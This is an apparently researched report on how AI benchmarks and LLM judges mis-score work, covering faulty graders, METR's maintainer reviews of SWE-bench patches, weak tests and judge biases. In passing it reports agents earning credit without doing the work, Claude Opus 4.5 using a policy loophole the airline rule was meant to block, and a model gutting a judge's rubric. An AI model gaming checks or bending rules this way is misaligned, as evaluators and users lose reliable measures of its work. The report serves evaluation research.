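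Sometimes a test leaves out information the model needs to answer correctly. PolicyGuardBench gives the model a policy and a summary of what an agent did, and the model has to decide whether the agent broke the policy. In the stricter edition's test set, 143 of the 11,545 records fall into 60 groups in which the model sees identical material but the reference answers conflict. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of those 143 records wrong. It is impossible to tell from the records alone whether the summaries left out the detail that distinguished the cases or some of the labels are mistaken.

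### A different rule in the grader

A grader can apply a different rule from the one stated in the task, even when the task is clear and its reference answer is right. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a person. Anthropic reports that several of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only work that exceeded it. An agent that stopped on reaching the target, as instructed, failed, while one that ignored the target and kept improving its result passed. As well as lowering scores, the fault therefore favoured models that paid less attention to their instructions.

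METR has since revised its task suite, removing 15 tasks, updating 53 and expanding the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of the removals and updates addressed confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks on which agents could easily earn credit without doing the work. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to random variation. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide.

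Xiao and Cai found similar mismatches that led graders to accept incorrect work. In an office simulation called TheAgentCompany, the agent has to tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. They submitted replies with the right totals but the wrong budget decisions, and the grader gave full marks because it checked only the totals. A manager who relied on such a reply might order equipment that the department couldn't afford. In WorkArena++, a scheduling task allowed at most one hour between requests, but the grader applied a limit of 24 hours and accepted a two-hour gap.

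The largest effect came from a grader that deletes full stops, including decimal points, before reading a number. It scores a tax test in the LegalBench collection that tells the model to state the amount first. When a model answered $259,487.13 and the reference was $259,487, the grader read the answer as 25,948,713 and rejected it. Xiao and Cai corrected the grader without changing any responses or reference answers, and the acceptance rate rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. This was an obvious failure of the test itself, because anyone who had read a few of the rejected answers would have noticed it.

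### Good work that the key did not anticipate

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains how Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95%. The largest part of the increase came from changing the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Switching from the benchmark's standard software to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78%, before any change to the grading. The same switch lowered the older Claude Opus 4.1's score by almost ten points. The published 42% therefore measured the model and its software together, although readers could easily take it as a measure of the model alone.

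The score rose from 78% to 95% because the developers corrected problems with the tasks and grading. They had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range calculated from the variation between those runs. On some tasks all three runs had given the same number, so the interval shrank to a single point and the grader rejected answers that differed by a tiny rounding error. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. After checking the model's work, the developers changed their verdict on eight tasks and removed a ninth, which nobody could complete because a dataset was no longer online.

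When the developers built the benchmark, the best agent scored around 20%, and these faults hardly mattered because agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. Opus 4.5, however, often used a correct method that differed slightly from the expected one. An answer key written for weaker systems can therefore become less accurate as models improve.

The airline loophole in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is harder to judge. The policy prohibits flight changes on basic economy tickets, and the agent had to refuse such requests to pass. But the policy also allows any passenger to change cabin, and passengers in the higher cabins to change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents this as an insightful and legitimate solution that the benchmark marked as a failure only because nobody had anticipated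 it.

A more detailed technical report from Anthropic describes the route less favorably, as a way to reach an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent, and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The customer got a better answer than the one in the key, but had to pay for an upgrade. Whether the airline also got a better result depends on why it restricts basic economy tickets. The agent followed the rule's purpose if the airline wants people who need flexibility to pay for it, but defeated it if the airline wants those bookings never to change. The policy didn't make clear which was intended. When Anthropic added wording that ruled out any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loophole.

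The company also corrected several other faults in the airline tasks and tested three of its models again.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected version. Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to level with it. The faults affected each model differently, so adding a fixed amount to every score would not have produced the corrected results. Anthropic made the corrections itself, and the models being compared are its own, so an outside check would be useful. It submitted the corrections to the benchmark's developers and advises against using the original airline section to compare models.

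### Repairing tasks and keys

Anthropic recommends using a task only if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on the same answer. Everything the grader checks should also be clear from the task description. An audit of Terminal-Bench, for example, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in only one location. Stating that location in the task would keep correct scripts from failing because they were saved elsewhere.

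This remedy can make a test less realistic. If the airline task told the agent to compare every departure time with the database, the 5 PM error would probably become rarer in the test. But real customers don't give such instructions, so the score would be a weaker measure of how the agent treats them. Requirements that any competent worker would meet without being told belong in the grader, not in the task instructions, and someone has to decide which those are. The name of a new function in the pylint task clearly isn't one of them.

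That decision takes expert time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would accept. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, reports that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro. At 40 hours per task, a benchmark the size of SWE-Bench Pro's public set would take more than 29,000 hours, or roughly 15 years for one person working full-time.

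Repairing an existing benchmark takes less work than building a new one, but it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Xiao and Cai distinguish corrections that require new responses from those that don't. Evaluators can fix a grader that deletes full stops, or a reference answer with a missing zero, and then rescore the responses they have kept. If they add a missing rule to a question, the old responses no longer match the question, so the evaluators have to test every model again.

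## Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

Repairing a benchmark's tests and descriptions makes its results fairer, but the tests still check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. In software, researchers can measure what the tests miss because most large projects have maintainers, who read the code as well as run it when deciding whether to accept a proposed change.

### What the two sets of tests can detect

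A patch is a set of changes to a program's code, such as a repair on SWE-bench. The benchmark's fail-to-pass tests must go from failing to passing, and its pass-to-pass tests must keep passing.

Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year but always returns "no". The tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. The old code fails the tests for 2000 and 2024, which are the fail-to-pass tests, and passes the one for 2023, which is the pass-to-pass test. An agent replaces the function with a single line that returns "yes" if the year is divisible by 4. All three tests pass, and the agent gets full marks.

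But a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the new function is wrong about 1900 and 2100. The year 2000 is one of the few century years for which the short rule gives the right answer, so the test for 2000 misses the error even though it seems to cover the exception.

Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Here any one test gives 100% coverage because the function has only one line. Coverage can't reveal the fault because the fault is a condition the agent left out.

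Adding tests at random helps only slowly. The function errs on three years in every 400, so the chance that 100 randomly drawn years all miss the bug is

(397/400)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 47%.

Tests would need about 400 randomly chosen years to have a 95% chance of catching the error. Someone who knows the leap-year rule could catch it by testing only the year 1900.

Real benchmarks miss faults in the same way. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original developers had changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite on patches from three AI tools, 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct failed.

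One example comes from the mathematics library sympy. With a certain setting switched off, creating a point crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were real numbers. An AI tool fixed the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests, but with the setting off, the library would now accept points with imaginary coordinates.

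Unlike these faults, some can't be exposed by any input. Suppose an agent writes the leap-year rule correctly but pastes it into five parts of the program instead of writing one function and calling it five times. The program gives the right answer for every year, so a test that compares answers can't distinguish it from a version with one function. A maintainer would object because anyone who later changes the rule has to find all five copies.

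Cognition gives an example from FrontierCode, its benchmark of whether maintainers would accept a patch. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. Sending the whole warning through the function was a condition of acceptance, so the patch failed.

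### What maintainers accepted

In a study published in March, METR (2026) measured how often maintainers would reject patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Together they reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the tests while 31 had failed.

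The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would for a normal review, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a reason. The patches included 47 written by people, which the projects had already merged into their main code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Many of the rejections probably concerned small points, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

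Because the maintainers also rejected good human work, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, but maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%, a raw gap of 34.9 points. The adjustment raises the 21% to about 31%, and METR reports an adjusted gap of 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

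METR's error figures leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which rests on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and those values would give gaps of about 18 and 30 points respectively. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects and accepted them more readily, which would make the adjusted gap too large. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally have counted against a patch.

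The reasons for rejection ranged from poor code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, to breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Better tests could have caught some of these errors, so style alone doesn't explain why code that passes its tests is rejected.

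The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

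METR calculated the gap by assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, provided a check on this assumption. On one issue (3.7%), the tests had failed a valid patch. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR did not choose the patches at random. Correcting for the 3.7% rate hardly changed the results.

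The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient after seeing several attempts at the same issue.

The models had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. The issues were old, and the maintainers had to work without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change. METR lists these among the study's limits and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September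 2025.

The evidence on whether the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, said on X that even gaps of this size close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sixfold improvement takes about 8 to 16 months.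 A later model might then satisfy maintainers on 50-minute tasks, but the tests could still overstate its performance on longer ones.

### The smaller study from 2025

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used fewer but much harder tasks.

| | 2025 study | March 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 | 95 |
| Projects | stdlib-js and hypothesis | scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest |
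| Average size of the human patch | More than 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Reviewers | METR's own researchers | Four maintainers, not told who wrote each patch |
| Success rate on the tests | 38% | About 56% |
| Result of the review | None of 15 patches mergeable as they stood | Roughly half of passing patches rejected, after adjustment |

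Only four of the 15 patches reviewed in the 2025 study had passed the tests, so its far worse result could be due to chance. In the later study, maintainers accepted about three in eight of the passing patches before any adjustment. At that rate, four passing patches would all be rejected about 15% of the time. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the smaller one can't show whether harder tasks widen the gap.

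The four passing patches had faults that the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function. In the later study, in 2026, METR asked the maintainers to ignore the most common of these faults, the lack of adequate tests, so that study probably understates how often a real project would send a patch back.

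METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable. The original work had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, so an agent's patch could save time even if it needed repairs. However, the 26-minute estimate is very rough and does not include the time a reviewer would spend finding the faults.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Models have improved considerably since both studies. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No one appears to have directly repeated METR's study with models this recent, though several newer benchmarks are meant to capture maintainers' standards in criteria a machine can apply.

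In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), the best models were Claude Opus 5.5 with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Each patch earns points for the criteria it meets but gets zero if it fails a blocker, a requirement without which a maintainer would refuse to merge it, so these figures are not acceptance rates. Because Cognition made the tasks harder than in its previous edition, a low score may reflect difficult programming as well as high standards. Scores on *sudo L7* (2026) have the same ambiguity. Its strongest agents pass about half their attempts, and more than half of the criteria they must meet concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent overstates what it has done.

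Other work suggests that the leading models now lose fewer points to poor quality alone. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) puts the quality penalty on FrontierCode at 1.25 to 7.59 points, and finds that stronger models write cleaner code. That is much less than METR's 24 points, but METR's gap also included patches that did not work, and the tasks and criteria were different. Security was a much larger problem. On the SusVibes benchmark, the same models' pass rates were 38 to 44 points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests.

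A common complaint is that agents change more code than they need to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified from 18 recent models. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. The researchers then removed each block of code in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks were unnecessary by this measure, compared with about 14% of a developer's. Under a stricter check that also compared how the program behaved, developers had the smaller share of unnecessary blocks. The evidence that agents write more unnecessary code than people is therefore mixed.

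A merged patch can also need more work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged agent contributions and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human contributions in the same projects. At the time of merging, the contributions that would need fixing looked much like the rest. METR's measure, whether a maintainer would merge a patch, therefore misses some faults too.

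### What stronger checks add

Property-based testing replaces a list of examples with a rule that should hold for every input. Software then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the leap-year function, a good rule is that any 400 consecutive years include exactly 97 leap years. The faulty function counts 100 and fails immediately. But it passes other true rules, such as that every leap year is divisible by 4, or that two years 400 years apart get the same answer. If the developer had chosen one of those rules, no number of random inputs would have exposed the error.

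Evaluators can compare a new patch with a trusted solution where one exists. Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests that would pass on the human patch and fail on the AI patch, or the reverse. They found differences in behaviour in 29.6% of the AI patches that SWE-bench had accepted. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because a bug report often leaves details open. They inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were incorrect. This method finds inputs that nobody had thought to test, but a person still has to decide which behaviour is right. It also can't detect duplicated code in a patch that behaves the same as the trusted solution.

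Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and checks whether any test fails. If the tool changes the 4 in the faulty leap-year function to a 5, the test for 2024 fails, which makes the tests look adequate. If it starts from the correct function and deletes the exception for century years, all three tests still pass, and the developer can see that a test for 1900 is missing. Mutation testing is therefore most informative on a complete solution.

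Goel and colleagues injected 1,962 such bugs into patches for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. Tests that agents had added caught 68.1%, including 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. Using both sets would catch about 82%, so adding agents' tests to a benchmark would be an easy improvement. However, the injected bugs are small artificial edits, and a misunderstanding of the problem, like the one in sympy, may be harder to catch.

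An agent's tests can also be worthless. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. In most of them, the added tests also passed on the old, slow code. Cognition guards against this by running an agent's tests on the unrepaired program and requiring them to fail. A leap-year test for 2024 would meet this requirement, unlike one for 2023, but it would not reveal the missing exception.

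Static analysis examines code without running it. It can find the five copies of the leap-year rule, unused variables, and functions that are hard to follow. One common measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a function. The faulty leap-year function scores better on this measure than the correct one because leaving out the exception gives it fewer paths.

These measures are also a poor guide to how easy code is to build on, according to Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. The researchers removed working functions from existing projects and had agents rewrite them until the original tests passed. Agents then attempted a further task, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model GLM 4.7 completed 45.2% of these tasks when it started from human code and 32.0% when it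 started from agent code. That was the largest drop across four models and four benchmarks, and in a few cases agents did as well or better when they started from agent code. Complexity and similar measures mostly did not explain the difference. The best predictors were subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the original tests had not caught.

A rubric can include things that none of these methods cover. Cognition combines tests with limits on which files a patch may change, commands that check the project's style, and an LLM judge that assesses readability and design. The newer edition adds criteria for thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in similar code nearby. Someone has to think of each criterion in advance, and the judge has to apply it correctly.

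In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports that LLM judges give too much credit for tidy names, clear structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. In one experiment, a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model tried to improve its instructions. The second model replaced the rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped returning usable ratings and the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, which means that giving every program a 3 was more accurate than using the judge with its original rubric. The exact figures matter less than how easily the fault went unnoticed, because the experiment covered only 54 code directories and a model had produced the reference ratings for 39 of them.

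*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), another recent benchmark, was designed to rely on LLM judges as little as possible. Criteria graded by an LLM carry only 0.85% of the total weight. The team also tested many of the graders on patches of known quality, including valid alternative solutions, lazy attempts and deliberate cheats. These choices make the verdicts more dependable, but code that is merely hard to read will lose few marks.

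Maintainers can also reject a well-written patch because the change itself is a bad idea. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed the 26 public coding benchmarks that six leading developers reported with their main model releases over a year. In 24 of them, each task states the required behaviour in advance and the grader checks whether the agent achieved it. None of the 26 is documented as assessing whether that behaviour is sound.

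## How language-model judges pass plausible errors

Evaluators usually use an LLM judge to automatically grade work that can't be run and tested like a program, such as an essay, a legal opinion or a summary of a patient's notes. The judge can notice faults that no test covers, but it can also accept a false statement because the statement looks true.

### From an answer to a verdict

A benchmark on Korean fire-safety law shows how simple a language-model judge's setup can be. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions from a government petition website, along with the National Fire Agency's official replies. One person had asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area. Software pastes the question, the official reply and the tested model's answer into a fixed template for the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under a one-sentence rubric,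 the judge must return 1 if the answer is correct and complete enough compared with the official reply, and 0 if not, with no explanation.

The judge has no separate rule for what "complete enough" means. Like any language model, it uses everything in the template to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the character it produces is the verdict. Features of the text can therefore make a pass (a 1) more likely whether or not the rubric mentions them. Some evaluators run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, which reduces random variation but not any consistent tendency.

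Rubrics can also let errors through by design. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina et al., 2026) tests whether chatbots remember what users have told them. Its judges grade answers 0 if they are wrong, 1 if they are incomplete, 2 if they match the reference answer, and 3 if they have the right key meaning but add details the reference doesn't support. Grades 2 and 3 both count as correct, so a chatbot that remembers a user's birthday but invents a party could pass even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

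Both benchmarks score an answer against a reference. Without a reference, evaluators can ask the judge to score the answer alone or to say which of two answers is better. Comparing two answers is often easier than deciding whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. But if both are bad, the judge still has to pick one unless it is allowed to reject both. The order of the answers can also affect the result, so careful evaluators run each comparison in both orders.

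The judging format can change the conclusion. When Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant legal documents, the share of its answers that the judge marked correct rose from 24.5% to 59.0%. When the judge had to choose between GPT-4o's answer and the official reply, GPT-4o's win rate rose only from 16.0% to 17.5%. For another model, Exaone 3.5 7.8B, the share marked correct more than tripled while the win rate fell slightly. A correct answer can still be worse than an expert's, so an answer that loses such a comparison may still be acceptable.

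### Evidence the judge never sees

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed this reply to an LLM judge three times without the passages, and the judge found no error each time. When they included the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the price range. The judge could not have detected the error from the reply alone, because a careful assistant should decline to guess when information is missing.

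The study, published in October 2026, used seven public datasets in which people had already marked the errors, or a program or answer key could identify them. Kumar and colleagues kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only the material they gave it. In one condition, they gave it the output, sometimes with the question. In the other, they also included what the output had to be consistent with, such as a source article. They repeated the main comparison with three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8.

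The clearest results come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge rejects and the share of supported claims it accepts. The three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, where guessing would score 50%, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

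The judge made fewer errors of both kinds when it could see the document. It wrongly rejected 15% of the supported claims, down from 43%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that it still wrongly accepted 26–30% of the unsupported claims, down from 40–44%.

Other results from the study are less certain. When the judge commented freely on long answers, Kumar and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether each complaint referred to an error that human annotators had marked. No person audited these decisions. By the small model's count, seeing the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under a different rule, which credited the judge whenever it quoted the faulty text, the shares were 95% without the source and 92% with it. But judges without the source flagged 73 to 80% of the text even in error-free answers, so they were bound to quote many real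 errors by chance. The results for the 1,100 claims don't depend on matching complaints to errors, because the judge gave a verdict on each claim.

Checking an answer more closely is no substitute for comparing it with the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a check for contradictions within an answer, the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%. The false statements contradicted the source but were consistent with the rest of the answer.

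A judge without evidence isn't always lenient, however. The table shows its error rates on two of the datasets. Some of these rates were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What the judge sees | Wrong items it passes | Right items it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentences in news summaries** | | |
| The summary alone | 7% | 80% |
| The summary and the article | 16% | 31% |
| The summary and a reference summary | 5% | 85% |
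| The summary, the article and a reference summary | 7% | 70% |
| **Short factual answers** | | |
| The question and the answer | 17% | 54% |
| The same, with background material | 15% | 15% |
| The same, with a reference answer instead | 12% | 4% |

With only the summary, the judge rejected most sentences, including most of the correct ones. Giving it the article as well made it far more accurate overall but raised its false-pass rate from 7% to 16%. The figures for news summaries depend on how the small model decided whether the judge had found an error. A second model credited the judge about 20 percentage points less often, both with and without the article, so the true false-pass rates may be higher.

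Developers also use judges' comments to improve answers, but a judge without the evidence can make them worse. On a test of following instructions, a set of answers met 84% of the requirements. After models revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the answers met only 70%. Telling the models to revise without any comments raised the figure from 84% to 87%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm as one that saw neither. In deployed systems, such requirements are often in hidden instructions that the judge never receives.

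### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to work out the right answer. If its own answer is wrong, it tends to pass answers that make the same mistake and fail those that don't. Judges of mathematical proofs have this problem too.

The results on short factual answers hint at how this happens. Without the background material, the judge rejected 20% of the right answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and use that as a reference. They can't be sure, because the instructions also differed slightly.

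A judge given a reference answer doesn't have to solve the question itself. On the same dataset, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%, compared with 85.2% for the background material. But most of the improvement came from fewer false fails, as the table shows, while false passes fell only from 17% to 12%. Some of the improvement was also automatic, because a right answer to a short factual question largely repeats the reference.

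References can make judging worse when many different answers are acceptable. Two good summaries of a news story select different facts, so a true sentence in one may have no counterpart in the other. Giving the judge a reference summary in addition to the article raised false fails from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article.

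The Korean fire-safety questions suit a reference answer better because each has an official reply. Two of the study's authors graded a set of GPT-4o's answers and agreed with the judge on 88.3% of them. The judge passed about 3% of the wrong answers (0.9% of all answers) and failed 15% of the right ones (10.8% of all answers). Some of the wrong answers it passed were generic and omitted a necessary detail, such as the role of the Ministry of National Defense. The right answers it failed often gave more detail than a brief official reply. Overall, the judge passed 62% of the answers, while the human graders passed 72%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for such a gap.

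Other judges given reference answers are more lenient. In RUMBA, two judges graded answers to the same 1,543 questions, one in Russian and the other in English translation. A linguist examined the cases where each judge disagreed with human graders.

| | POLLUX (Russian) | DeepSeek-R1 (English) |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 21 | 36 |
| False fails | 37 | 11 |
| Wrong grade, but the same pass-or-fail result | 19 | 49 |
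| Total errors | 77 | 96 |

DeepSeek-R1 passed 36 wrong answers, which is 2.3% of all the questions but a larger share of the wrong answers. If a fifth of the answers had been wrong, it would have passed about 12% of the wrong ones. Most of both judges' errors came from misjudging whether the answer and the reference had the same key meaning (87 of DeepSeek-R1's 96 errors and 50 of POLLUX's 77). In 21 cases, POLLUX's reasoning was mostly plausible but its verdict didn't follow from it, so reading a judge's explanation isn't enough to confirm the verdict.

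There is more evidence about language-model judges in medicine than in most subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 it compared on how often judges agreed with experts, the rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The lowest rate came from a task in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a biomedical term was an exact match for a concept, too broad, too narrow or unrelated.

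A judge can agree with human annotators on ordinary cases but do poorly on harder ones. In one reviewed study, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.78). When the researchers altered the concepts, the kappa fell to 0.24. The measured agreement also depends on whether a judge has to match one expert or most of them. Another judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

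### Length, polish and a confident tone

Language models learn from text in which good writing and sound content often go together. Polished writing can therefore make a judge model more likely to give a favourable verdict, even when the rubric covers only accuracy.

*AI与人* (张, 2026), an article for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes OpRaise, a study led by the University of Cambridge. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities, covering 87 assignments. The researchers tried different instructions, gave the models the full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks, and required a justification for each judgement. Accuracy still ranged from 35% to 65%, and only about half of the marks matched the degree class that the human markers had awarded.

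All three models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had a wider vocabulary or used more complex sentences. Good essays often have these features, but the researchers concluded that the models gave them too much weight and the quality of the argument too little. The models' marks also bunched in the middle. On average, they marked an essay a few points lower than human markers who had given it 75, a first-class mark, and a few points higher than those who had given a weak essay 50. The models were closest to the human markers between 50 and 60, and least reliable at identifying the best and worst work.

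When the models marked the same essay again, they gave almost the same mark. Their errors were therefore mostly consistent, and averaging several attempts would not remove them. Human markers also disagree about essays, so a match rate of about half doesn't prove that a second human marker would have matched much more often.

Li and colleagues found similar problems in medicine. LLM judges rewarded fluent text that contained factual errors, and mistook clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for professional credibility. In a study of summaries of patient records, LLM judges sometimes tracked experts' scores less closely than BERTScore, an older automatic measure of text similarity. A chatbot examiner marked medical students leniently until it was explicitly told to be stricter.

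### Preferences shared with the writer

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and that probability is high for text it would write itself. If a judge tends to favour text to which it assigns a high probability, it will favour its own answers and those of similar models.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes how Jinming Yang and colleagues tried to measure 20 models' bias toward their own answers. A model may prefer its own answer because it is better, so the researchers built pairs of answers that were meant to be equally good. Any consistent preference would then be bias. More capable models were no less biased, and in some comparisons they were more biased. The method depends on the answers in each pair being equally good, which the researchers established without human labels.

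The preference can also spread through training data. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, and the new model picks up some of the older model's style. If the older model or a closely related model later judges the new model's output, it may favor that style. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can rarely check for this.

A comparison of literature reviews shows how far such preferences may distort a ranking. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers to compare pairs of reviews on topics they knew, without being told who had written them. These experts ranked the human drafts first, and AI systems won only 23% of the decisive matches against those drafts. An LLM judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, was then given 500 of the comparisons and ranked the human drafts eighth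 out of ten and GPT-5.2 first.

The judge was much better at ranking the AI systems against one another. Without the human drafts, its ranking for overall usefulness matched the experts' except that two pairs of adjacent systems were swapped. Both swaps favoured a Qwen system, though with only two swaps this could easily be chance. A developer who compared only AI systems would have had little reason to suspect the judge.

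The experts and the judge also voted separately on four narrower criteria. The table shows how often they agreed.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Two experts | Two LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

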